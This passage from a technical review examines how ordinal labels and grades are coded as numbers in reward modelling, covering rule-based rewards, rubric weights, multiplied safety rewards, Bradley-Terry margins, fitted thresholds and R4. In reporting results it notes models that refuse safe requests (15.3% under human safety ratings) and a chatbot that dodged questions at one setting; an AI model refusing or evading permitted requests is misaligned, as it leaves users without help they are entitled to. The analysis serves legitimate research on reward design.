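OpenAI had earlier developed a way to choose the size of one reward by looking at the other. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) started with a reward model that scored only helpfulness, and added rules about when and how a chatbot should refuse. A language model estimated whether simple statements about a reply were true, such as "it apologises" or "it criticises the user". These estimates gave the probability that the reply belonged to each of five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws in style, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content.

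The total reward is the helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of these probabilities. To find the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts, ranked them by the rules, and minimised the following loss over pairs of replies:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse reply - total reward of the better reply)

The loss is zero only if the better reply's total reward is at least 1 point higher than the other's. If the helpfulness model gives 3 to a reply with disallowed content and 0.5 to a polite refusal, the rule-based score must be at least 3.5 higher for the refusal. With only about 20 weights for each type of request, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

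Researchers on the team then judged replies from three large models without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Replies with disallowed content | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 0% | 15.3% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 2.7% | 3.0% |

An appendix tests the size of a coding directly. Mu and colleagues replaced the fitted weights with evenly spaced numbers for the classes, from 1 for ideal to -1 for disallowed, with 1/3 for flawed style and -1/3 for the other two. They trained one medium-sized model on these numbers and another on the same numbers multiplied by ten. (The appendix seems to have swapped two column headings, so the figures below follow the paper's text.)

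| Rule reward | No disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Even steps | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Even steps, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

Multiplying the numbers by ten made the model somewhat safer and somewhat more prone to refuse safe requests, but its main effect was on style. With the smaller numbers, an ideal refusal earns only 0.67 more than one with flawed style, which differences in the helpfulness score can easily outweigh. The comparison with the fitted weights is harder to interpret because the fitted version also weighted each statement separately.

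Fitting puts the classes in order but doesn't measure how bad each one is. The loss requires the same minimum gap of 1 between an ideal refusal and a clumsy one as between an ideal refusal and instructions for a bomb. How much risk of disallowed content the model learns to accept therefore depends partly on arbitrary results of the fit.

### Rubrics

More recent work often scores replies with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) labels each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall and gives each label a weight. Importance is then another ordinal label that someone has to turn into a number.

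The grade on each criterion may also need to be coded as a number. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for no, partial or full credit, while *RubricEM* (2026) uses 0, 1 and 2. Both put partial credit halfway between none and full. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) recommends at least three grades because pass-or-fail verdicts hide some changes in a judge's underlying scores. The paper doesn't compare policies trained on pass-or-fail verdicts with policies trained on three or more grades.

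Adding up a rubric's points can reward padding. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) observes that rubrics list many things to include and few to avoid. Suppose each required fact adds 1 point and a false claim subtracts 3. A paragraph that adds five required facts and one false claim gains 2 points. To fix this, the paper has the judge raise the penalty for a violation until it at least equals what the reply could gain by covering more items.

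Giving critical criteria a moderately larger weight may not prevent a reply that fails them from scoring well. One rubric tested in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) triples the weight of critical criteria, which make up 13.5% of the list. If all criteria start with equal weights, tripling these raises their share of the points to only about a third, so a reply can fail every critical criterion and still get most of the points. *V-Rubrics* (2026) instead cancels all other credit when a reply contains a confirmed pitfall. That makes the judge's accuracy on pitfalls much more important, since one false alarm wipes out a good reply's reward.

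Some methods change the weights during training. *Focal Reward* (2026) shifts weight towards criteria that replies seldom satisfy. *MetaRubric* (2026) does something similar with four classes of severity, but limits the changes to preserve the rubric's priorities. The limit seems sensible, because a criterion that the model often fails gives it something to learn but isn't necessarily important.

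Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the pattern of passes and failures as evidence about one underlying quality instead of assigning points, much as an exam board can estimate ability from the questions a student got right. Their method scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO on average across four sets of tasks. It assumes that all the criteria measure the same thing, so it can't be used to decide how much helpfulness would make up for a loss of safety.

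Experiments that varied the weights mostly found small effects. *RUBAS* (2026) compared weights chosen by a judge for each task with one fixed set, and the two differed in safety by 0.1 to 3.0 points across three models. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) mixed two rubric rewards in ratios of 5:3, 1:1 and 3:5, and results stayed within 1.3%. These results suggest that moderate changes to weights matter little when goals rarely conflict, since a reply that is better on every criterion wins under any positive weights. They provide little evidence about a change like the one from -1 to -5 in the drain example.

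A clean test of the points given to each level would keep the same levels and change only their numbers. The comparison by Garg and colleagues mentioned earlier, where a four-level scale did much better than one from 0 to 10, comes close. But the four levels were worth -2, -1, 1 and 2, so the spacing and zero point changed along with the number of levels. The four-level scale did lower the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts on the training domain, though, from 85% to 83%.

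### Making a bad score hard to offset

When two ratings from 1 to 5 are added, a reply rated 5 and 1 gets the same total as one rated 3 and 3. Many people would prefer the second reply if the 1 is for safety. Applying a *concave* transformation to each rating before adding favours the second reply, because each further step up the scale adds less than the one before. With natural logarithms, the first reply gets log 5 + log 1 = 1.61 and the second gets log 3 + log 3 = 2.20.

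For a rating with three labels, a concave transformation of evenly spaced codes is a coding with m above 0.5. Examples are the logarithmic coding of robot ratings and the safety coding (1, 0, -5), which has m = 0.83.

Multiplying two positive scores ranks replies in the same order as adding their logarithms. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a multiplied reward that OpenAI used for GPT-5. One model scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, another scores safety from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance, and the reward is the product. A reply with a severe violation gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is, and a borderline reply with a safety score of 0.5 needs twice the helpfulness score of a fully safe reply to get the same reward.

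Multiplication makes the zero point matter even for a single reply. Adding 1 to every safety score would give a fully helpful but severely unsafe reply a reward of 1 × 1 = 1, and a safe reply with a helpfulness of 0.4 a reward of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. If the scores were summed instead, the extra 1 would raise both rewards equally. The product also gives 0 to every useless reply, whether it is safe or dangerous. Yuan and colleagues report that their training improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and made replies more helpful. They compared it with training that rewarded correct refusals, so the result doesn't show whether multiplying works better than adding.

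Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tested a concave curve against a plain sum. They borrowed its shape from economists' descriptions of how satisfaction grows with consumption. For a reward r and a threshold τ that counts as satisfactory, the version they chose is

- log(r - τ + 1) if r is above τ
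- β × (r - τ) if r is at or below τ

With τ = 0 and β = 2, the transformation turns rewards of 3, 0 and -3 into 1.39, 0 and -6. The experiment used Gemma 2B, a small language model, as the chatbot and as the basis for two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Only the harmlessness reward was transformed before the two were added. A language model then compared the resulting chatbot's replies with those of a chatbot trained on the sum of the untransformed rewards.

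When ties are excluded, the judge preferred the transformed version in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives 61% for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness.

These numbers come from the best of 24 settings, and results at the other settings vary widely. With β = 3, the preference rate excluding ties was 59% for harmlessness and 63% for helpfulness. With β = 1, it was 88% for harmlessness and 7% for helpfulness, because the chatbot dodged questions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that the results are somewhat sensitive to the settings.

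They also tried versions with a straight line in place of the logarithm, described in their appendix. When β is 1, these versions only subtract the constant τ from the reward, which should leave the best policy unchanged. Yet with τ = 5 the chatbot won 67% of the untied comparisons on harmlessness, and with τ = -1 it won 67% of those on helpfulness. If subtracting a constant can change the results that much, much of the reported gain may be chance variation between training runs.

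The more basic objection is that the curve is itself a hand-chosen coding. No rater said that harmlessness becomes satisfactory at 0 or that shortfalls should count double. The 0 has no fixed meaning, because the reward models learned from comparisons, which determine only the differences between scores. Adding 2 to every harmlessness score wouldn't change how well the reward model fits its data, but the same curve would then treat many more replies as satisfactory.

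The same objection applies to a plain sum, which is the special case with a straight line and β = 1. To choose between the formulas, someone has to decide how much extra helpfulness would make up for a given loss of safety. The comparisons used to train the two reward models couldn't determine this, because raters judged either helpfulness or safety in each comparison, never both.

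## Graded comparisons: slightly better, better, significantly better

Raters who compare two replies often grade how much better the chosen one is, such as slightly better, better or significantly better. These grades are ordinal too, so someone has to choose a numeric value for each.

### From choices to distances

Most reward models that learn from comparisons use the *Bradley-Terry model*, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives every reply a reward and assumes that the rater's choice depends on the difference d between the rewards of replies A and B:

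P(rater prefers A) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(-d))

Differences of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to probabilities of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. To fit the rewards, engineers minimise

loss = -log σ(d)

where d is now the reward of the reply the rater chose minus the reward of the other one.

The distances between rewards come from disagreement among raters. If 73% of raters prefer A to B, the total loss is smallest when A's reward is 1 higher. If every rater prefers A, a larger distance always lowers the loss, so no finite distance minimizes it. Suppose two replies about the wine stain are identical except that one misspells "carpet". Nearly everyone will choose the correct spelling, so the model will give the two replies very different rewards, although the error is trivial. A grade of "slightly better" contains the information needed to correct this.

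### Margins, weights and soft labels

Engineers have added grades to the Bradley-Terry loss in three ways, each of which needs a number for every grade.

- A *margin* changes the loss to -log σ(d - margin), so the chosen reply has to be further ahead. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models of that name, tries margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure".
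- A *weight* changes it to -weight × log σ(d), so some comparisons count more than others. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, use weights of 3, 2 and 1 for "much better", "better" and "slightly better".
- A *soft label* q treats the rater's choice as only probably right, with the loss -q log σ(d) - (1 - q) log σ(-d). Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as an example for four grades.

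These methods ask for different things. Take a pair for which the reward model already puts the chosen reply 2 ahead. Training changes d in proportion to the slope of the loss, with the sign reversed. This push on d is 1 - σ(d) for the plain loss, 1 - σ(d - margin) with a margin, weight × (1 - σ(d)) with a weight, and q - σ(d) with a soft label. At d = 2 that gives:

| Loss | Push if the top grade | Push if "slightly better" |
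|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Margin of 3 or 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Weight of 3 or 1 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Soft label of 0.95 or 0.75 | 0.07 | -0.13 |

The push from the soft label for "slightly better" is negative, so training moves the two rewards closer together. It stops when the distance between them, d, equals log(q / (1 - q)), where q is the soft label. This distance is 1.10 for a label of 0.75 and 2.94 for 0.95, so choosing soft labels is another way of choosing distances. Margins and weights have no stopping point, so they can't keep the misspelt reply close to the correct one.

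The methods also differ when raters disagree. Suppose 90% of raters choose A and 10% choose B, all using the top grade. The plain loss gives A a reward 2.20 higher than B's. A weight of 3 leaves this gap unchanged because it multiplies both sides of the disagreement. A margin of 3 raises the gap to 5.08, and a soft label of 0.95 lowers it to 1.82.

Weights change the fitted difference in reward only when the grades differ. If three raters find A slightly better and one finds B much better, the unweighted loss puts A's reward 1.10 above B's. If an engineer sets the weights to 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", the one strong preference cancels the three slight ones and the rewards are equal.

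"Significantly better" may mean that the difference in quality is large, which suggests a margin, or that the rater is sure of the choice, which suggests a soft label or a weight. There is some evidence that it reflects how sure the rater is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people repeat 75 comparisons. They chose the same side again 73.9% of the time after a "much better" and 58.6% of the time after a "slightly better", though the second figure comes from only 29 comparisons. The two meanings conflict when a reply is worse only because of a misspelling, since raters are certain but the difference in quality is small. A soft label of 0.75 wrongly implies that a quarter of raters would prefer the misspelt reply, but it gives a more sensible distance between the two rewards than a label near 1 would.

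### What hand-set numbers achieved

In the *Llama 2* experiment, the reward model agreed with raters on this percentage of test comparisons:

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

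Margins improved accuracy a little. Tripling them made almost no further difference to accuracy but pushed the scores towards two clusters at the extremes. *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes. For instance, if the KL penalty's strength is fixed, wider gaps between rewards let the policy move further from the reference model.

Meta dropped the margin a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says the margin helped less as the amount of data grew, but gives no figures. One plausible reason is that in a large dataset, the amount of disagreement between raters already shows how far apart responses are, so the grades add less. Meta still used the grades to select data, keeping only pairs with one of the top two grades, which is the same as giving the four grades weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0.

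Wang and colleagues compared margins and weights on 6,766 pairs, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They had already made one coding decision before training. They numbered the grades from -3 for "Response 1 is much better" to 3 for "Response 2 is much better", with no option for 0, then averaged the three most similar grades for each pair and rounded the result. In this numbering, the step between the two "slightly better" grades is twice as large as any other. They discarded the 22% of pairs that averaged 0. The RewardBench scores were:

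| Loss | Trained from the chatbot | Trained from a model that predicts helpfulness scores |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The helpfulness model scored 93.0 on its own, and only the loss that used weights improved on that score. Each score is the best among several saved versions of a model, which makes small differences less reliable. The advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues trained chatbots directly on the comparisons. The three losses gave 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, with an uncertainty of about 3 points.

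They suggest that margins do worse because they penalise correct predictions. If a rater says "much better" and the reward model scores the preferred reply 1 point higher, the loss is 2.13 with a margin of 3 but 0.94 with a weight of 3. This criticism is fair if the reward model only has to pick the better reply. If the size of the gap also matters, the margin should penalise a gap that is too small. RewardBench checks only the order of the replies, so it can't measure whether the margin improved the gaps.

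*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that margins alone brought only minor gains on strong preferences, which its reward model tended to overfit. Soft labels slowed the overfitting, as expected from a loss with a finite target, and combining the two worked particularly well. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to discard the grade and keep only which response was preferred.

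### Fitting the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues object that these methods don't explain how a rater chooses a grade, so there is no principled way to choose between margins of 3, 2, 1 and margins of 5, 2, 1. They instead use *ordinal regression*, the kind of model that Liddell and Kruschke recommend for survey answers. In this model, the rater perceives the reward difference with some random error, and thresholds divide that difference into grades. They fit the thresholds together with the rewards.

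In the version called *ordered logit*, the probability of a given grade or a lower one is

P(grade k or lower) = σ(t_k - d)

where t_k is the threshold at the top of grade k, and d is the reward of A minus the reward of B. Suppose a rater can say that B is better, that the replies are about the same, or that A is better, and the thresholds are -1 and 1. If A is 2 ahead, the probabilities are:

- B is better: σ(-1 - 2) = 0.05
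- About the same: σ(1 - 2) - σ(-1 - 2) = 0.27 - 0.05 = 0.22
- A is better: 1 - σ(1 - 2) = 0.73

If the rater says "A is better", the push on d is 0.27. If the rater says "about the same", it is -0.68, which moves the two rewards closer together. A grade with a threshold on each side pulls d towards the midpoint between them. "Slightly better" can therefore keep the misspelt reply's reward close to the correct one's without anyone choosing the gap in advance.

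Fitted numbers have their own problem, because the rewards and thresholds can grow together. Multiplying everything in the example by 10 puts A 20 ahead, moves the thresholds to -10 and 10, and raises the probability of "A is better" from 0.73 to 0.99995. If the network can place every training pair between the right thresholds, increasing the scale further always lowers the loss, so there is no best solution. Pairs on the wrong side of a threshold limit this growth because their loss rises with the scale. With d = 0.5 and a grade of "A is better", multiplying by 10 raises the loss from 0.97 to 5.0. But a large network can memorise much of its training data, and the thresholds did keep growing in Afsharrad and colleagues' experiments.

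They solve this by adding a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. Of the values of λ they tried, 0.1 to 5 worked best. The overall size of the rewards therefore still depends partly on an engineer's choice of λ. Squaring also makes the penalty largest for the outermost thresholds, so it can affect the spacing between thresholds.

### Fitted thresholds against hand-set numbers

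Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and on its larger successor, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe. Both datasets use grades from -3 to 3. The version of ordinal regression that did best makes the thresholds symmetric, so that "A is much better" starts as far from zero as "B is much better". Its RewardBench averages, with the highest in each row in bold, were:

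| Data | Model | Margins | Weights | Soft labels | Symmetric thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.722 | **0.843** |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 0.749 | **0.800** | 0.694 | 0.779 |
| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 0.768 | 0.781 | **0.807** | 0.768 |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.805 | **0.807** |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 0.727 | **0.756** | 0.699 | 0.749 |
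| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.700 | **0.764** |

Fitted thresholds have the highest mean over the six rows, 0.785, against 0.768 for weights, 0.754 for margins and 0.738 for soft labels, but a hand-set method scores highest in three of the six. On RM-Bench, a harder test, symmetric thresholds beat all three hand-set methods in four of the six settings. The advantage is modest, and each result comes from a single random seed.

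Another of their experiments suggests how much such scores vary by chance. They moved some of the HelpSteer2 training grades one step up or down at random and retrained the Llama model. With 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the grades moved, it scored 0.828, 0.829, 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 on the original grades. The score was 0.035 below the original with 75% of the grades moved but slightly above it with all of them moved, so a gap of 0.04 between two methods in one setting shouldn't count for much.

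Afsharrad and colleagues take this experiment as evidence that fitted thresholds absorb raters' errors. It also suggests that RewardBench scores hardly depend on the exact grades. Moving a grade one step can turn "slightly better" into a tie or into "better", but it never reverses a preference. The main comparison omits plain Bradley-Terry, so it doesn't show whether grades help at all.

### Predicting the grade

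Fitted thresholds also let the reward model predict which grade a rater will give. Using Llama with symmetric thresholds, Afsharrad and colleagues report exact predictions for about 55% of comparisons in HelpSteer3's validation set and 29.7% of the 448 pairs in HelpSteer2's test set. The gap is probably mainly because HelpSteer3 has more than four times as many pairs as HelpSteer2. The datasets also have different distributions of grades, which affects how easy the grades are to guess.

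The lower figure is not far above what a model would score by always predicting a tie. The same HelpSteer2 set appears to shrink from 448 pairs to 352 once ties are removed, so that model would be right about 21% of the time. The share of predictions within one grade, 72.5%, is more impressive.

Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to reward models that had already been trained with margins, weights or soft labels. These models predicted the exact grade only 11% to 16% of the time, and the team concluded that thresholds and rewards must be learned together. But always predicting a tie would have been more accurate, so the failure probably has a more basic cause. The team fitted the thresholds to pairs that each network had already trained on for five epochs (passes through the data), and Wang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models overfit HelpSteer2 after one. Reward differences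 on memorised pairs don't reliably predict those on new pairs, so fitting the thresholds to fresh comparisons would have been a fairer test.

### Smaller errors or smaller rewards

One comparison does include plain Bradley-Terry. On RewardBench, the Llama model trained with the plain loss scored the wrong reply higher 433 times, compared with 282 for the one trained with symmetric thresholds. In these errors, the wrong reply led by an average of 3.83 with the plain loss and 0.50 with symmetric thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model with symmetric thresholds errs only on ambiguous cases and with low confidence.

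The mean error could be smaller only because the rewards are on a smaller scale. Dividing every reward in the plain model by 7.6 would also give a mean error of 0.50, but the model would still make the same 433 mistakes. The penalty on thresholds keeps rewards small. In Afsharrad and colleagues' HelpSteer3 runs, rewards on new data settled between about -2 and 2. Nothing limits a plain Bradley-Terry model's rewards in this way, and the best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores from -33.5 to 2.7.

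The largest errors fit the same explanation. They were about 20 in the plain model and 2.5 with thresholds, about five times the mean in each case, as one would expect if the two sets of errors had similarly shaped distributions and differed mainly in scale. A proper test would divide each error by the typical reward difference in the same model, but the paper doesn't do this.

The fall in errors doesn't depend on the scale, so it is better evidence of improved judgement. The count is a little puzzling, since 282 errors in RewardBench's 2,985 tasks would mean 90.6% accuracy, well above the 84.3% in the main results. RewardBench averages over categories of different sizes, which may explain part of the gap.

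### A distribution over nine scores

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies the ordered scale to each reply instead of to the comparison. A language model reads one reply and assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 9. Training raises the probability that the chosen reply scores higher than the other. If A has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 5, and B is equally likely to be a 5 or a 2, the probability that A scores higher is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

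The method can also use ratings of single replies. A rating of bad corresponds to scores of 1–3, normal to 4–6, and good to 7–9, and training moves probability into the range that matches the rating. After training, the reward is the average score, weighted by probability. In the example, the reward is 6.8 for A and 3.5 for B.

Training with this loss uses only the order of the scores. If someone renamed the score 8 as 80 and 9 as 90, the probability that A beats B would still be 0.8, but A's reward would rise from 6.8 to 50. The equal steps between scores come from the final averaging and from whatever the language model already associates with the digits. The centres of the three regions are 8, 5 and 2, so m is about 0.5, as in (1, 0, -1). The paper suggests subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the average, so that a reply that might score 8 or 2 would be worth less than one certain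 to score 5. This would favour safe replies much as a higher m does, but an engineer would have to set one more number.

The predictions seem good. Replacing the loss with plain Bradley-Terry lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points on each benchmark. Adding ratings mostly from GPT-4o didn't help the 32-billion-parameter model overall (73.9 with them, 74.2 without), but ratings from human experts raised a smaller model's role-play score from 68.1 to 70.2. A Bradley-Terry model that used the same expert ratings scored 67.9. The paper calls that baseline a margin, but it is a weight, because its formula multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10.

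Moving the boundaries between bad, normal and good changed the overall score by only 0.1. This suggests that their exact placement matters little for picking the better reply, which is all the benchmarks test.

### How raters use words

Thresholds may differ between annotation companies as well as between individual raters. In HelpSteer3, annotators from Scale AI graded the general, science and coding pairs, and their most common verdicts were near "better" for one reply or the other. Annotators from another company, Translated, graded the multilingual pairs, and their verdicts clustered around no preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the replies more alike.

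Afsharrad and colleagues fit one set of thresholds to the whole dataset. If the companies' rating habits explain the difference, the reward model has to fit Scale AI's stronger ratings by learning larger reward differences on coding questions than on multilingual ones. A policy trained on those rewards would then learn more strongly from coding. Separate thresholds for each company would fix this, but could hide a real difference if the multilingual replies were in fact more alike.

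Asking people to compare preferences avoids relying on words like "slightly" and "significantly". In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), judges see two pairs of replies and say which pair has the larger gap between its better and worse reply. Enough consistent answers would rank these gaps by size. But even a perfect scale of quality might not match people's answers to the standard gamble.

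The fitted distances also depend on the assumed shape of raters' errors. Bradley-Terry and ordered logit assume a logistic distribution, but statisticians often use a normal distribution instead. Suppose raters prefer a good reply to a normal reply 90% of the time, and a normal reply to a bad reply 99% of the time. The table shows the distances that fit these figures under logistic, normal and Cauchy distributions. The Cauchy distribution allows occasional huge errors.

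| Assumed errors | Good minus normal | Normal minus bad | m | Predicted share who prefer good to bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.28 | 2.33 | 0.64 | 99.98% |
| Logistic | 2.20 | 4.60 | 0.68 | 99.89% |
| Cauchy | 3.08 | 31.8 | 0.91 | 99.1% |

The raters' choices are the same under all three assumptions, but a policy choosing between a certain normal reply and a gamble with an 80% chance of a good one should gamble under the first two and choose the normal reply under the third. The last column shows that collecting direct comparisons of good and bad replies would eventually favour one assumption. Telling the normal and logistic versions apart would take thousands of these comparisons, because their predictions differ by less than one choice in a thousand.

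## Methods that use only the order of the labels

Fitted thresholds let a reward model estimate the distances between labels, but the estimates depend on what the engineer assumes about raters' errors. Some researchers train on the order of the labels alone, so their code never replaces a label with a number. The resulting policy still has an implicit m, which is the chance of success at which it switches from a certain normal outcome to a gamble.

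### Sorting returns into bands

In rating-based reinforcement learning, which White and colleagues introduced, people label short clips of a simulated robot. A reward model predicts a reward for each step and adds these up to get the clip's return. The method rescales the returns so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1, then divides this range into one band per label. The method sets the boundaries itself, using the number of clips given each label. If people called 40 of 100 clips bad, the boundary between bad and normal goes midway between the 40th and 41st lowest returns.

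If R is a clip's rescaled return and the band for label i runs from B_i to B_{i+1}, the modelled probability that a rater gives label i is proportional to

exp(-k × (R - B_i) × (R - B_{i+1}))

where k sets how sharply the label depends on the return. Inside the band one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive and label i is the likeliest. Training adjusts the rewards to make the labels that raters actually gave more probable.

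White and colleagues write that a label's probability peaks at the centre of its band. Multiplying out the exponent shows that this holds, at least roughly, only for the labels in the middle:

-kR² + k(B_i + B_{i+1})R - kB_iB_{i+1}

The first term is the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The rest is linear in R and steepest for the top label, so that label's probability keeps rising until R = 1. With five equal bands and k = 30, the settings White and colleagues use as an illustration, the top label has a probability of 0.76 at the centre of its band and 0.92 at R = 1.

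With three labels, training therefore pushes good clips towards 1 and bad clips towards 0. If the normal clips are at x, the boundaries are at x/2 and (1 + x)/2, so the centre of the normal band is x/2 + 0.25. When x is 0.8, the centre is 0.65, and training lowers the normal clips. This lowers the boundaries too, so the normal clips keep falling until they settle at 0.5, which gives the labels the same even spacing as (1, 0, -1) without anyone having chosen it.

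The result of this calculation holds only if k is above about 1.4. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried values from 0.1 to 10 and recommend about 1. At k = 1, a clip in the middle of three equal bands has only a 36% chance of being labelled normal. The pull towards the centre is then so weak that normal clips drift to the nearer end in the same calculation. Real training is messier and may stop long before this happens, but k, which is meant to describe how noisy raters are, could determine whether normal clips end up with the same reward as good clips or bad ones.

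Settings other than m matter at least as much. With only two labels there is no m, but Rose and colleagues raised a simulated cheetah's score from 130 to almost 300 by changing the reward network's activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input.

Because the bands are in order, this loss is larger when a wrong label is further from the right one, so the objection from Wu and colleagues that it ignores this distance isn't quite right. With three equal bands and k = 30, the loss for a good clip is 3.4 if its return is at the centre of the normal band and 13.4 if it is at the centre of the bad one.

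The practical advantage of rating clips is that it is faster than comparing them. In White and colleagues' study, 20 volunteers gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and the policies trained on ratings did as well or better. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses AI models instead of volunteers to rate the robot's behaviour.

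### Ranking one behaviour per label

Kharyal and colleagues dispense with the bands. Their method, R4 (Ranked Return Regression for Reinforcement Learning), picks one behaviour at random from each label, predicts the return of each, and ranks the returns from 0 upwards. The loss is the mean squared difference between these ranks and the ratings, numbered 0 for bad, 1 for normal and 2 for good. In the paper's example, three behaviours have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, so the loss is

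[(0 - 1)² + (2 - 2)² + (1 - 0)²] / 3 = 2/3

Ordinary ranks would give no useful gradient for training, because they stay the same until one return overtakes another and then jump. R4 instead uses *soft ranks*, which change gradually when two returns are close together.

The paper proves that this loss is zero for exactly those reward functions that give every higher-rated behaviour a higher return than every lower-rated one. The theorem assumes that the rater has a fixed reward function and never mislabels anything, that the network can represent that function, and that the soft ranks equal the true ranks. The proof shows that the returns are in the right order exactly when the ranks match the ratings in every sample of one behaviour per label. A second theorem allows small errors in the soft ranks, up to 0.45 when there are three labels.

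White and colleagues' loss can rule out the rater's true reward function, because it pushes behaviours that share a label towards similar rewards even if the rater would value them differently.

Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with rating-based reinforcement learning and three methods that learn from comparisons. Software generated the feedback from each task's true reward. The table shows the true return at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

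| Task | R4 | Rating-based RL | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 |

The experiments gave R4 some advantage, because it used its own schedule for requesting ratings and the simulated rater used ten or more labels, a much finer scale than good, normal and bad. The paper reports that R4 learned significantly faster than every competing method on three tasks, but its appendix supports this only for the humanoid task.

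In a fairer test of the loss, R4 and rating-based reinforcement learning used the same fixed set of ratings. R4 scored higher at reaching with a robot arm (-19.9 against -39.1) and on a different cheetah task (3,638 against 1,746). On balancing a double pendulum, R4 learned faster, but the final scores were too close to tell apart.

R4 also did better with ratings from real people. Eight volunteers each gave 100 usable ratings on one or both of two tasks and chose how many labels to use, from 4 to 12. R4 averaged -27.7 against -44.6 on the robot arm and 1,410 against 724 on a one-legged hopper. Each reward model learned from a single person, so the experiment didn't have to combine ratings from strict and lenient raters.

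### What the order leaves open

The theorem guarantees that R4 allows every reward function that respects the order, and therefore every value of m. Suppose three behaviours, each one step long, are labelled good, normal and bad. Rewards of (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, 0.9, 0) both give a loss of zero but favour opposite policies in Weng's two-state example, so the choice between them has to be based on something other than the ratings.

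In R4, two settings help determine which returns the method learns. The first is the distance between neighbouring returns at which the usual form of soft ranking gives exact ranks, which is 1 in these experiments. The loss pushes returns apart until they reach this distance and then stops. The second is a small penalty on the square of the predicted rewards, which R4 adds when it collects ratings during training and which pulls the rewards towards zero. The smallest returns that are at least 1 apart are 1, 0 and -1, so the two settings together favour the most common hand-written coding. The penalty is weak and the network has its own biases, so this is only a tendency, and the paper doesn't measure m.

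When raters are inconsistent, the method depends more directly on the numbers assigned to the labels. An appendix to the paper shows that the loss then fits the average of the ratings, numbered 0, 1 and 2, so the labels are again equally spaced, as in (1, 0, -1).

R4 can succeed on these tasks without a sensible m. The simulated physics is deterministic, so the same movements from the same starting position lead to the same result. When a policy rarely has to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes, training it mainly requires identifying the best behaviour, and the order of the labels is enough for that.

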